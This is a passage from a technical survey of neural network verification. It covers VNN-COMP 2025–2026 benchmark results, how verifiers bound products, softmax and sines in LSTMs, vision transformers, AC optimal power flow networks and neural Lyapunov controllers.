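| SuperSimple | – | 61 | – | – | – | 26 |
| nnenum | – | – | 17 | 1 | 22 | 22 |

Dist-shift is now too easy to separate the leading tools. Three tools solved all 72 instances in 2025, and six did so in 2026. In 2026, SuperSimple proved all but 11 of the 64 true properties. PyRAT proved all 64 without documented splitting of smooth neurons, so input splitting may be enough for the harder cases. A perfect score on dist-shift therefore does not show that a tool could handle a classifier with hundreds of sigmoid neurons and thousands of varying pixels.

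In the cGAN benchmark, the image generator receives a distance and four random values, and the verifier must prove that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. More than half of the instances have counterexamples, so a tool can score fairly well without proving anything. In 2026, NNV solved 11 instances, CORA seven and n2v six, all by finding counterexamples.

Three tools solved all 21 cGAN instances in 2025, but none did in 2026. The number of proofs fell from nine to four for NeuralSAT, from five to zero for NNV and from seven to zero for nnenum. The 2026 benchmark has a new name, cgan2026, and a change in its instances or network files is a more likely cause of these drops than these three tools all getting worse in the same year. On cgan2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight properties and found 12 counterexamples, leaving one instance unsolved.

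The tools' results differed far more on NN4Sys. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances in both 2025 and 2026, while NeuralSAT solved 120 in 2025 and 121 in 2026. Every solved instance was a proof, so these counts include no counterexamples found by attacks.

Some NN4Sys properties limit the prediction error. Others require monotonicity, which means that a larger input must produce a larger output. To prove monotonicity, a verifier must compare the network's outputs for two related inputs. If it bounds the two outputs separately, their ranges can overlap even when the larger input's output is always larger, and the proof fails. A method that tracks how both outputs depend on the inputs can avoid this. The same difficulty arises in ReLU networks, so a low NN4Sys score does not necessarily mean that a verifier handles sigmoid poorly.

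α,β-CROWN solved 168 more NN4Sys instances than SuperSimple, although both use the same library to compute bounds. Refinement probably accounts for much of the difference, but SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, and some of the networks are large, with up to 37 million parameters. The competition results do not show whether α,β-CROWN solved the extra instances by splitting inputs, ReLU neurons or sigmoids. To find out, a user could rerun the benchmark with GenBaB's smooth splitting turned off and count how many fewer instances α,β-CROWN proves.

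## LSTMs and vision transformers

Sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU each take a single input. LSTMs and transformers also multiply two values that both depend on the network's input, and transformers divide by such values. For these operations, a verifier has to enclose a curved surface instead of a curve.

### Where the products come from

An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, called the cell state, from each step to the next. At every step it computes three gates f, i and o, which are sigmoids and so lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate value g, which is a tanh. The gates decide how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the candidate to add and how much to pass on:

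new c = f × old c + i × g

output = o × tanh(new c)

Each cell therefore needs three products and five activations per step. One LSTM that Shi and colleagues tested has 32 cells and reads an MNIST image as seven slices, so it computes 672 products and 1,120 activations per image. Loose bounds on an early product also loosen the bounds at every later step.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each attention head computes three more lists per patch, called the query, the key and the value. The score between two patches is the dot product of one patch's query and the other's key, so it is a sum of products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head multiplies the weights by the values to get a weighted average. Each patch has a score with every patch, including itself, so the number of scores grows with the square of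 the number of patches. A small fully connected block follows attention and uses an ordinary activation function, which is ReLU in the transformers that Shi and colleagues tested.

Those transformers also contain squares and square roots. These probably come from layer normalization, which divides a list of numbers by its standard deviation and recomputes that deviation for every input.

### Enclosing a product between planes

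Multiplying out nonnegative terms such as x − p and y − q gives the planes that enclose a product. With x in [p, P] and y in [q, Q], there are four:

- xy ≥ qx + py − pq
- xy ≥ Qx + Py − PQ
- xy ≤ Qx + py − pQ
- xy ≤ qx + Py − Pq

If an LSTM gate f lies in [0.4, 0.6] and a cell state c lies in [−1, 1], the planes −f + 0.4c + 0.4 and f + 0.6c − 0.6 bound the product fc from below. The average of these lower planes is 0.5c − 0.1, and the average of the two upper planes is 0.5c + 0.1. The product therefore stays within 0.1 of 0.5c.

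On each side, the verifier can use either plane or any mix of the two. Every mix leaves the same volume between the lower and upper planes, but the best one depends on the rest of the network, so Shi and colleagues tune the mix to improve the final bound on h.

If the two factors of a product range over intervals of widths w and v, the volume between the planes that bound the product is w²v²/2. Splitting one interval in half only halves the total volume. Splitting both reduces it to a quarter but produces four subproblems. A single split removes all of a ReLU's relaxation error, so splitting a product helps much less.

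Attention makes this worse because each score is a sum of many products, each with its own error. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) argues that plane bounds on dot products may be too loose for real-world models.

### Enclosing softmax

A verifier can build softmax out of exponentials, a sum and a division, but bounding each part by its range alone gives loose bounds. If two scores each lie in [−0.5, 0.5], each exponential is between 0.61 and 1.65, and their sum is between 1.21 and 3.30. Dividing the extremes puts the first weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although a softmax weight can never exceed 1. The true range is 0.27 to 0.73. Linear relaxations give tighter bounds because they capture that the same exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but some looseness remains.

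*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds the softmax-weighted average as a whole instead of splitting softmax into parts. It treats the values being averaged as fixed coefficients. Raising a score pulls the average towards that score's coefficient, so the average is smallest when scores with small coefficients are at the top of their intervals and scores with large coefficients are at the bottom. After sorting the coefficients, the verifier only has to find where the scores switch from top to bottom. With 16 patches, it checks at most 17 of the 65,536 combinations of interval ends.

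They also prove that no bound based on the score intervals alone can be tighter. Further improvement has to use relations the intervals leave out, such as two scores that rise together or a value that changes with its score. On attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, their verifier matched or beat both α-CROWN (CROWN with adjustable lines) and branch-and-bound baselines with a fraction of the computation. A better enclosure can thus replace some of the splitting, at least on models of this kind.

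Another option is to change the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* cites work on transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, which has no exponentials. Verifying their robustness then becomes an optimisation problem with integer variables and quadratic constraints, which existing solvers accept.

### LSTM results

Shi and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with PROVER, a verifier specialised for recurrent networks. The MNIST model comes from the PROVER paper and uses ε = 0.01. It is the hardest model in that paper's main experiments, where PROVER already proves more than 90% of the instances on the others. Shi and colleagues trained the two CIFAR-10 models themselves, with ε = 1/255, and fed each image to the LSTM as four patches.

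| LSTM | PROVER | α,β-CROWN, no branching | α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 cells | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 cells | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 cells | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Most of α,β-CROWN's improvement over PROVER comes from better bounds. On the MNIST model, it proved 19 more properties than PROVER before any branching, and branching added two. Branching added four properties on one CIFAR-10 model and five on the other. None of these networks contains a ReLU, so the small gains from branching came entirely from splitting smooth operations.

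The CIFAR-10 counts look much worse than the MNIST count partly because the researchers removed the CIFAR-10 instances that basic CROWN could prove. Even so, 80 and 86 of the 100 remaining instances are undecided.

GenBaB's fixed intervals may be one reason branching helps so little. Narrowing the cell state at the first step should also narrow it at every later step, but GenBaB keeps the old intervals for those steps. Recomputing them after each split, as CLIPPER does for control systems, might help, but it would allow fewer splits per second.

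### Transformer results

The gains on transformers look far more impressive. Shi and colleagues trained four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested them with ε = 1/255. Each model is named for its number of layers and attention heads, so ViT-1-3 has one layer and three heads. DeepT is a verifier for transformers that uses a form of zonotope and does not branch.

| Model | DeepT | No branching | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Attack upper bound |
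|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-1-3 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| ViT-1-6 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| ViT-2-3 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| ViT-2-6 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Total | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 | 300 |

GenBaB raised the total from 22 to 242, which reads like a triumph for splitting smooth operations. The middle column changes that reading. Splitting only the ReLUs in the fully connected blocks already proves 235 properties. Adding products, divisions and exponentials to the list of things to split contributes seven more, or about 3% of the whole gain. (ReLU splitting also does most of the work on the power-flow networks.)

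On each of the four models, the verifier proved the same number of properties whether it chose which ReLU to split with GenBaB's BBPS rule or with α,β-CROWN's default rule for ReLU networks.

DeepT's near-zero results are weak evidence of how well it works, because the researchers had removed every instance that basic CROWN could prove, and α,β-CROWN without branching did only slightly better on the two one-layer models.

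Other transformers may still need smooth splitting. These four use ReLU, but many use GELU. With GELU in the fully connected blocks, there would be no ReLUs to split, so all branching would have to be on smooth operations. Shi and colleagues did not test a GELU transformer, but branching helped a lot on their GELU image classifiers.

Shi and colleagues also tested networks that consist mainly of attention. They took three MNIST models, each with a single self-attention layer, from earlier work by Dennis Wei and colleagues, who had derived bounds specifically for softmax. Each model has 500 test images, with ε = 0.02.

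| Model | Wei and colleagues' bounds | α,β-CROWN, no branching | GenBaB | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

Branching added 67 proofs on the medium model and 56 on the big one. Shi and colleagues name the vision transformers and the power-flow networks as the only models in their main experiments that contain ReLU. If the medium and big attention models contain no ReLU, the whole gain comes from smooth operations. On the big model, the dedicated softmax bounds beat α,β-CROWN only when it ran without branching, and 250 images remain undecided even with GenBaB. The obvious thing to try there would be combining tighter softmax bounds with branching.

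### The VNN-COMP ViT benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team built the competition's ViT benchmark from the same line of work. The benchmark has two CIFAR-10 networks, which Ladner and colleagues describe as deliberately shallow and narrow.

| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Layers | Heads | Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_2_3_16 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 2/255 | 59.78% |
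| IBP_3_3_8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1/255 | 62.21% |

The designers trained both networks mainly on adversarial examples. For the second, they added a small penalty on loose interval bounds, which pushes the network towards weights that are easier to verify. They also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. Batch normalization uses averages fixed during training, so it is linear at test time and needs no relaxation.

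The patch size affects the number of attention scores more than the extra layer does. A 32 × 32 image splits into four 16 × 16 patches or sixteen 8 × 8 patches. Counting only the patches, PGD_2_3_16 computes 96 attention scores per image and IBP_3_3_8 computes 2,304.

All 200 instances use ε = 1/255 and a 100-second time limit. The table gives the number of proofs in the two most recent competitions, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues.

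| Tool | 2025 (of 200) | 2026 (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | – | 111 |
| PyRAT | 83 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 63 |
| n2v | – | 20 |

None of the three tools that took part in both years improved. NeuralSAT's loss of four and α,β-CROWN's loss of two probably mean little. NeuralSAT's team lists the same code version and type of machine for both years, so a drop of four can occur without any change to the tool. PyRAT's loss of 13 is more likely to be meaningful, and its switch to a GPU machine with half as many processors may have hurt it here.

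The table leaves out ACT, whose 200 reported proofs in 2026 remain unconfirmed. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds to answer each of the first 150 instances, both those that another tool proved in two seconds and those on which every other tool failed. A single pass of bound propagation can be that fast, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the instances that a basic pass could prove. The benchmark also has few false properties that could expose a mistake. Because the competition accepted ACT's answers, α,β-CROWN's score for ViT fell from 100 to 61.5, although it solved almost as many instances as before.

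### What the running times reveal about the failures

The instance tables do not show why a tool failed, but the times of the successful runs give some clues.

The first 100 instances appear to belong to one network and the rest to the other. On the first group, α,β-CROWN finished most of its proofs in under four seconds and nearly all within a minute. It finished few in the last 40 seconds, so doubling the time limit would probably add few proofs on this network. The remaining instances seem to need either far more splitting or tighter bounds. On the second group, many of its proofs took 25 to 60 seconds, so speed matters more there.

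All 20 of n2v's proofs are in the second group, and most took between 40 and 48 seconds. Such similar times suggest that n2v ran a single long analysis on each instance, with no refinement afterwards. It proved nothing in the first group, where it may have run out of time or returned "unknown". NNV's team entered the whole regular track, but NNV has no ViT results, probably because it timed out on every instance.

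Running several verifiers would not help much. Across the first 150 instances, α,β-CROWN proved almost every property that Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT or n2v proved.

### The distance to transformers in use

The two benchmark networks have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the 2021 paper that introduced vision transformers, has about 86 million, more than a thousand times as many. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each and usually splits an image into 196 patches, so it computes about 5.5 million attention scores per image, compared with 2,304 in the larger benchmark network. Large language models have billions of parameters and often process thousands of tokens.

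The benchmark transformers are also inaccurate, misclassifying about four in ten unaltered images. The 2026 competition included a convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10 that its designer had trained specifically for verification. According to Ladner and colleagues, that network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% of the test set at ε = 2/255, twice the perturbation size used for the transformers. Both transformers classify a smaller share of images correctly even without perturbation. Different training explains part of this difference, but a transformer is still a poor choice for anyone who needs a verified image classifier today and is free to choose the architecture.

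Research on larger models is at an early stage. With Vertex-Softmax, the computation needed to bound each softmax grows only slightly faster than the number of patches, but its reported tests use small image datasets. NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT (2026), cited by Ladner and colleagues. Its title describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

One workaround for language tasks is to leave the transformer out of the proof. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses Sentence-BERT, a transformer, to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, and verifies only a small ReLU classifier that takes 30 of these numbers as input. The designers reword each sentence in many ways, draw a box around the resulting lists, and ask whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and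 finding counterexamples for 662. A proof covers the whole box, but a new rewording may fall outside it because the proof doesn't constrain the transformer's output.

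## Optimal power flow networks

Most of the smooth operations in a network for optimal power flow come from the physics of alternating current. The part that makes the prediction uses only ReLU, but the prediction has to satisfy the equations of a power grid, which contain sines, cosines and products. A verifier has to include those equations to check that the prediction satisfies them. In the image classifiers and transformers above, by contrast, the smooth operations are a design choice, and a designer who wants easier proofs can often use ReLU instead.

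### What the network predicts

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading a line or pushing a voltage out of range. The equations are nonlinear, so a conventional solver takes many steps to solve them. Operators must repeat the calculation whenever demand changes, and planners may want it for thousands of scenarios.

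A neural network trained on solved examples produces an answer in a single pass, which is much faster. However, the answer is not guaranteed to satisfy the equations. The predicted flows may not balance at a bus, or may exceed a line's limit.

The ml4acopf benchmark tests whether such violations stay small. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed it for VNN-COMP 2023. The neural network's inputs are the active and reactive power that each load draws. Active power does useful work, while reactive power moves back and forth between source and load, where it takes up line capacity and affects voltages.

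### Where the sines and products come from

The voltage at bus i has a magnitude vᵢ and a phase angle θᵢ, which measures how far its wave is ahead of a reference wave. For a simple line between buses i and j, the active power leaving bus i is

pᵢⱼ = g·vᵢ² − vᵢvⱼ·(g·cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + b·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where g and b are constants of the line, and b is normally negative. The formula contains a square, a sine, a cosine and several products, and all of their inputs depend on the network's prediction.

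For example, a line might have g = 5 and b = −15, with both voltages equal to 1 and an angle difference of 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. The power leaving bus i is then 5 − (4.975 − 1.498) = 1.522. Grid models usually measure power in units of 100 megawatts (MW), so this is about 152 MW. The same formula with the buses exchanged gives −1.473, so about 147 MW arrive at bus j and the line loses 5 MW as heat.

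Power must balance at every bus, so generation minus load must equal the sum of the flows into the lines. Similar equations cover reactive power. The limit on each line adds more squared terms because it applies to the active and reactive flows together, requiring that p² + q² not exceed the square of the line's rating.

AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023), the repository from which the competition files come, uses a grid with 14 buses, five generators, 11 loads and 20 lines as its example. Its network has 22 inputs, two per load, and 186 outputs:

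| Output | Number |
|---|---|
| Active and reactive power of each generator | 10 |
| Voltage magnitude and angle at each bus | 28 |
| Active and reactive flow at both ends of each line | 80 |
| Violation of the thermal limit at both ends of each line | 40 |
| Active and reactive power imbalance at each bus | 28 |

The first two rows describe the proposed operating point. The power-flow equations determine the other 148 outputs from it. Even if the network computes each sine, cosine and product only once per line, computing the flows alone takes 20 sines, 20 cosines and 60 products for this small grid.

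### What a verifier must prove

The properties concern four kinds of constraint: power balance at each bus, thermal limits on the lines, limits on each generator's output, and limits on voltage magnitude. Each property starts from a load profile for which a feasible solution exists. The verifier must show that the constraint violation stays within a tolerance for every load profile in a box around that one.

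The box allows each load to change by a set percentage, with some random noise added to its size. For active power balance at bus i, the tolerance in AI4OPT's example is

|imbalance at i| ≤ max(0.001, 0.01 × active load at i).

If a unit is 100 MW, a bus with a 50 MW load may be out of balance by 0.5 MW, and a bus with no load by 0.1 MW. The same rule applies to reactive power.

A box also contains load combinations that would rarely occur, such as active demand rising at a bus while reactive demand falls there. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws. A proof over the whole box is therefore stronger than an operator needs, but a counterexample may involve a load pattern that would never occur on the grid.

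A proof is also limited to loads near one profile, on a grid with all its lines in service. It doesn't cover cost, so a network could pass every test while recommending generator settings that are far more expensive than the best ones.

### Why the physics is inside the network

VNN-LIB 1.0, the property language the competition used when the benchmark appeared, cannot express trigonometric functions. A property file can limit the network's inputs and outputs, but it cannot include the load-balance equations, which contain sines of predicted angles. The designers therefore built the equations into the network. The first part of the network predicts the solution using only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The second part computes the prediction's constraint violations using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. The property file then only needs to set upper bounds on certain outputs.

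LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, used a similar workaround. Its property compares the network's output with a linear formula in the inputs, which the language also could not express. The benchmark therefore added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the formula.

This construction lets any verifier that accepts the operations work on the problem, but it makes the proof depend on the second part being correct. If that part contains the wrong constant for one line, a verifier can produce a valid proof that does not apply to the real grid. Anyone using such a proof should compare the equations in the ONNX file with the grid data. A simple check is to feed in a few operating points from a conventional solver and confirm that the computed violations are close to zero.

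VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes the need for the workaround. According to Ladner and colleagues, it supports nonlinear operations and linear arithmetic in properties, and one property can refer to several networks. It also has a formal grammar and a type system. With version 1.0, every team had to write its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. Version 2.0 comes with parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml.

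A designer could now leave the predictor as an operator would deploy it and write the power-flow equations in the property file, where an engineer can read them. The tolerance could also depend on the perturbed load instead of being a fixed number. These changes would not make the proof easier, because the verifier would still have to bound the same sines and products. A tool that accepts version 2.0 may not support all of its constructs. In 2026, several tools fell back to the 1.0 files when they encountered a construct they did not recognise.

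Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track, including ml4acopf, came in both versions. According to its description, ml4acopf still has the equations inside the network, so its 2.0 files probably state the same output limits in the new syntax. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from next year.

### How small intervals have to be

Power balance is hard to verify because it is a small difference between large numbers. A bus may receive 150 MW from one line and send 100 MW into another, while the tolerance is a fraction of a megawatt. If the angle difference in the example line varied between 0.09 and 0.11, the flow could change by about 30 MW, so a verifier that bounded each flow separately could not prove the balance. The balance holds only because the generation, the load and the other flows change with that flow, so the verifier must track how they all depend on the same inputs.

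Linear bound propagation does this, but each enclosure of a smooth operation leaves an error that cannot cancel. The largest error in the example comes from multiplying vᵢvⱼ by the sine. If vᵢvⱼ lies between 0.98 and 1.02 and the sine between 0.09 and 0.11, the planes that bound their product keep it within 0.0002 of a linear formula. The line's constant multiplies this error by 15, giving 0.003, or 0.3 MW. The error from this one product on one line is therefore three times the tolerance at a bus with no load.

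Halving one of the two intervals reduces the error to 0.15 MW, and halving both reduces it to 0.075 MW, but a bus usually has several lines. The error grows with the product of the two widths, so doubling the size of the load changes can roughly quadruple it. When a proof fails, trying a box half as wide is therefore a useful first test. If the proof succeeds on the smaller box, the verifier can often cover the original box in smaller pieces, provided only a few loads vary.

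### ReLU splitting does most of the work

Shi and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN with different kinds of splitting on the 23 instances of the 2023 version. The attack falsified one instance, leaving 22 that could be true.

| Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| No branching | 16 |
| Splitting ReLUs only | 18 or 21, depending on how the verifier chooses the ReLU |
| GenBaB, splitting ReLUs and smooth operations | 22 |

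GenBaB decided every instance. Splitting smooth operations added between one and four proofs. With the better rule for choosing which ReLU to split, five of the six extra proofs needed no smooth splitting.

A likely reason is that the two parts of the network contribute different amounts of error. For a small box of loads, the predicted voltages and angles vary little, and sine and cosine are almost straight over a short interval. The ReLUs in the predictor can cause a larger error, which the equations then multiply by constants such as 15. Splitting the ReLUs removes that error, but GenBaB keeps the intervals that enter the sines and products fixed, so the split does not narrow them. A property whose margin is smaller than the remaining error therefore still needs a split on a smooth nonlinearity.

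The choice of selection rule changed the number of proofs by three here but made no difference on the vision transformers. With only 23 instances, a difference of three is too small to show much about which rule is better in general. The result does suggest that a user with a similar network could start with α,β-CROWN, using ReLU splitting and more than one selection rule, and then add smooth splitting for the remaining properties.

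The same pattern may explain why some tools do well on this benchmark without documented support for splitting smooth functions. A good ml4acopf result shows that a tool can bound sines and products, but is weak evidence that it could verify a network made mostly of them.

### Competition results from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, only α,β-CROWN solved any instances. It proved 18 of the 23 properties and falsified one. It took 29 seconds on the first instance and less than three seconds on at least four others. Marabou's team also entered the benchmark but has no result on it, and left it off its list in 2024. PyRAT's team did not enter in 2023. The tool's description that year listed ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softmax, but not sine or cosine.

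The current version has 69 instances, built from 23 properties and nine networks, so each property probably runs on three networks. The benchmark's name now ends in 2024, which suggests the expansion dates from that year. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved, by proof or counterexample, followed by the number of proofs in 2026. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Tool | 2023 (of 23) | 2025 (of 69) | 2026 (of 69) | Proofs in 2026 |
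|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 63 | 68 | 62 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 66 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 48 | 45 |
| PyRAT | – | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| NNV | – | 17 | 19 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 17 | 17 |
| n2v | – | – | 16 | 13 |

SobolBox was also credited with solving 57 instances in 2025, but it relies on sampling, so this is not a count of proofs. In 2026 it found three counterexamples and reported no proofs.

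α,β-CROWN's share rose from 83% in 2023 to 91% in 2025 and 99% in 2026. The first increase is hard to interpret because the instances changed. The second is more meaningful, since both competitions had 69 instances, although the team could also adjust its settings for this benchmark between the two years.

NeuralSAT was absent in 2025 because its team entered only the regular track and the benchmark was in the extended track, as Kaulen and colleagues record. The same version of the code solved 48 instances a year later, so the absence is not evidence that the tool couldn't handle the networks. PyRAT solved only one more instance after moving to a GPU, compared with 123 more on NN4Sys, so a lack of computing power was probably not its main problem here.

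The number of counterexamples a tool found depended heavily on its attack. SuperSimple, which uses a simple gradient attack like the one the designers used to adjust the properties, found none in 2026. NeuralSAT, NNV and n2v found three each, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT found six each. At least six of the 69 properties are therefore false.

SuperSimple's 17 proofs are surprisingly few, since Shi and colleagues, using the same library, proved 16 of 22 properties on the older version without branching. The new instances may be harder, or SuperSimple may have run out of time on its CPU machine or handled only some of the nine networks. Ladner and colleagues do not explain how the networks for the same grid differ, so a user should check which of them contain sines and cosines before comparing the totals.

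### What remained unsolved

By 2026, α,β-CROWN had one unsolved instance left and Vibecheck had three. The benchmark's results table does not show how many of the unsolved instances timed out. It also does not divide the instances by grid or constraint, so it does not show whether, for example, thermal limits are harder to verify than power balance.

In 2023, the four unsolved instances were numbers 1, 2, 19 and 22, counting from zero. Brix and colleagues' table does not list the grids or constraints for these instances either, but the order of the instances in the benchmark files would identify them.

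Those four properties were probably true. α,β-CROWN proved 18 properties in the competition, and GenBaB later proved 22. Each also found one counterexample. Shi and colleagues generated their files from the original benchmark, so if the two sets of instances match, the later version proved all four. In that case, the predictor satisfied these properties, but the verifier failed to prove them in 2023.

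### The linear version of the problem

Engineers often use a simpler model called DC optimal power flow. Despite its name, it is an approximation of an alternating-current grid. It assumes that every voltage magnitude is 1, that lines lose no power and that angle differences are small enough to replace the sine by the angle itself. The flow on a line becomes

pᵢⱼ = −b·(θᵢ − θⱼ).

This formula is linear. If a ReLU network predicts the angles, the network and the grid equations together are piecewise linear, so an ordinary ReLU verifier can handle the whole problem.

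The DC model is less accurate than the AC model. On the example line, the DC formula gives 150 MW instead of 152 MW, and the 2.2 MW difference is more than four times the tolerance at a bus with a 50 MW load. The DC model also omits voltage magnitudes and reactive power, so it cannot represent the voltage limits. A DC proof can be useful for a network that replaces a DC calculation, but it is not a substitute for an AC proof.

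An earlier approach uses an optimisation solver to find the largest violation that a network can cause, instead of checking a fixed tolerance. It became much slower when moved from DC to AC. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes the AC problems as extremely hard, with up to five hours of computing for small power systems. The time limits for ml4acopf average ten minutes, but the two tasks are not equivalent, because finding the largest violation requires more information than a yes-or-no answer.

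A verifier can approximate the same information by repeating the test with different tolerances. If the largest violation is somewhere between 0 and 10 MW, testing 5 MW halves the range. Ten tests narrow the range to about 0.01 MW, as long as the verifier reaches a decision each time. The margin is tiny near the true value, so the last few tests are likely to be the slowest.

*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* also mentions a faster way to bound the worst case for networks that model AC power flow. The method combines semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, with extra constraints called Sherali–Adams cuts. These cuts come from multiplying known inequalities, which is also how a verifier obtains the planes around a product. The resulting bounds capture relations between several products at once, whereas GenBaB's planes enclose each product separately.

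### From test grids to real ones

The 14-bus grid is a standard test case that approximates part of the American Midwest's power grid in the early 1960s. The largest ml4acopf network has 402 inputs, two per load, so it covers 201 loads, which is consistent with the standard 300-bus test case. National transmission grids have thousands of buses, and the largest interconnected systems have tens of thousands.

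Larger test cases are easy to obtain, since the IEEE PES Task Force's *Power Grid Lib*, a public library for comparing AC-OPF methods, includes models with thousands of buses. Verification is the bottleneck because the number of sines and products grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines, and the predictor needs more neurons to describe more generators and voltages.

Research on AC-OPF has begun to move beyond the competition's grids. One approach uses the verifier during training to teach the network to reduce violations that the verifier cannot rule out, then repairs any remaining infeasible predictions. Researchers have tested this approach on systems of up to 793 buses. Repair may be more practical than a perfect predictor because a conventional solver can start from the network's answer and correct it, keeping some of the network's speed while satisfying the equations.

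Newer predictors are also larger for the same grid. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) studies CANOS-PF, a graph neural network, on the 14-bus grid. CANOS-PF solves the power-flow equations for given generator settings rather than finding the cheapest settings. It passes information between neighbouring buses 15 times. It has about 7.5 million parameters, 11 times as many as the largest ml4acopf network, even though the 14-bus grid is the smallest in the benchmark.

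The study searches for failures but does not try to prove their absence. One of its tests looks for inputs where the neural network predicts a value within its limit, but the true solution of the power-flow equations breaks that limit by a chosen margin. ml4acopf instead checks the power imbalance. When a grid is close to its maximum capacity, a small imbalance can accompany a large voltage error, so a prediction may pass the power-balance test and still be far from the state the grid would reach.

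One option for proving that the actual grid state stays within its limits is to treat the true voltages and angles as additional unknowns, require them to satisfy the power-flow equations, and prove that none of them can break a limit. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not directly express such a property. Version 2.0 can express the equations, but the verifier would then have to search over the unknown grid state as well as the loads, with sines and products linking every pair of connected buses.

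## Neural Lyapunov functions and controllers

A controller that keeps a drone hovering may have only six inputs, such as position, tilt and speed, but a proof of its stability must cover wide ranges of all of them. As with the power-flow networks, most of the smooth operations come from the physics. The equations of motion contain sines, cosines and products, while the controller is often a tiny ReLU network.

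### The conditions to prove

An equilibrium is a state in which the system remains, such as a motionless hover. The controller is stable if the system returns to the equilibrium from every nearby state, and the set of all states from which it returns is the region of attraction. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state an energy-like value that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling as the system moves, the state must approach the equilibrium.

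Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and then verify the pair. They treat time as a series of short steps. If x is the current state, x′ the next state and x* the equilibrium, the conditions are

V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x, and

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a small positive constant. The last condition makes V shrink by at least a fixed proportion at every step. With κ = 0.1, V is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

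The form of V guarantees the first two conditions, so the verifier only has to prove the decrease condition. One choice is V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*), where R is a matrix learned in training and ε is a small positive number. This V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else for any R.

V cannot decrease everywhere, because a motor with limited torque cannot recover from every state. The proof therefore covers a sublevel set, which consists of the states in a chosen box B where V(x) is below a threshold ρ. The next state must also stay inside B, since the proof covers nothing outside it. For every x in B, the verifier has to show that

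V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B.

A state that starts in the sublevel set then never leaves it, and V keeps shrinking.

Earlier methods proved the decrease over the whole box and then kept only the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues show how much this can leave out, using a system whose state shrinks by 10% per step in a square box, with V equal to the squared distance from the centre. Every state in the square converges, but the older approach certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the ball inside the cube would fill 8% of the volume.

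### Combining the controller and the equations of motion

The verifier receives one network whose input is the state x. The network computes the controller's command u(x), uses the equations of motion to compute the next state x′ from x and u(x), and evaluates V at both x and x′. It then uses a few comparisons to combine the conditions into a single score.

For an inverted pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, the new velocity is

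ω′ = ω + Δt · ((u(θ, ω) − bω)/(ml²) + (g/l) sin θ),

where Δt is the length of a step, m the mass, l the length, b the friction and g gravity. The only smooth operation here is a sine of an input. A drone that moves in a vertical plane, which researchers call a 2D quadrotor, is harder. Its sideways acceleration is −sin θ · (u₁ + u₂)/m, where u₁ and u₂ are the thrusts of its rotors, so the sine multiplies the controller's output. A quadratic V then squares the resulting velocity and multiplies it by other parts of the state. Any looseness in the bound on the sine passes through both products.

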